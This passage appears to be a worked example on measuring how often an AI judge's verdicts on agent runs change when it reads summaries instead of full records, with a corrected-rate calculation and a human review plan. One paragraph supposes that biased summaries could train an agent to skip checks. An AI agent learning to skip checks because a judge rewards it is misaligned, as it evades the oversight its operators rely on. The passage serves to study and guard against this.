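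p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)²

If 4% of verdicts change when the judge rereads the summaries and 6% when it rereads the full records, the corrected rate is 12% − (4% + 6%) / 2 = 7%. For an otherwise perfectly consistent judge, this would mean that the summary reversed the verdict on 7% of pairs.

The direction of the changes matters too. If the 48 changes are spread evenly, the summary mostly adds noise. If 40 of them go against a run that skipped a check, the summary biases the judge towards runs that skip checks, and an agent trained on the judge's preferences from summaries would probably learn to skip them.

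A changed verdict may still be wrong, because the judge may have misread the longer record. A person with access to the shop's databases can settle the 48 disputed pairs, and should also check some of the unchanged ones, where both versions of the record may have lacked the same fact. A random sample can miss rare problems. Even if none of the 400 verdicts changed, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as about 0.75%, so in addition to the random sample, the shop should send every run with a skipped check or a blocked payment to full review.

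If the changed verdicts have a common cause, such as a type of message that the program leaves out, the shop can add those messages to the summary and test again on new pairs. It also needs to test a fresh sample after each round of training, because the agent's behaviour may have changed.
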